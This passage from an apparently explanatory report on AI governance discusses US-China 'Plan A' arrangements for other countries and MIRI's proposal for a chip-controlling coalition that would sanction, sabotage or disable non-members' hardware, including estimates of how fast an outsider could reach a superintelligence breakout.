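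In Plan A, other countries would get data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems create. But Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Other countries with access but no vote would still depend on the two leading powers, which could withdraw that access.

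China has stated an interest in giving them more. In his July speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and promoted a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. A private bargain with Washington would fit poorly with that policy, so Beijing might insist on a role for the United Nations even if the two powers settled the main terms themselves.

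### Whether a partial coalition is enough

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Countries outside the agreement could not then replace their chips or secretly rent members' chips. Members would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer members would get help with the costs. Non-members would face bans on their AI services and trade restrictions. If a non-member moved towards superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling that country's hardware.

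This coalition must include the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so it would still require bargaining over chipmakers' income. MIRI's researchers also want every country with a very large stock of chips to join. Only countries with few chips and no way to make more could safely stay out.

How long such a country would remain harmless depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose an outsider has 100,000 chips, loses 9% of them each year and cannot replace them. If algorithms did not improve, it would need about 30 years to complete a breakout requiring 12 million chip-months. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every two years, it would need about five years. If they cut it by two-thirds each year, the recent rate that MIRI's researchers cite, it would need less than two and a half years.

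MIRI's researchers would bar citizens of member states from helping with banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. Progress elsewhere should be slower if the leading laboratories stop, and the researchers think a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. They accept, though, that a few experts who moved abroad could make a large difference.

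Two of their own examples cast doubt on whether sabotage and sanctions, the last line of defence, would stop a determined state outside the coalition. Foreign governments repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, while North Korea built the bomb despite severe sanctions. The coalition might have to use force against such a state, and its members would have to agree to that before the state finished.
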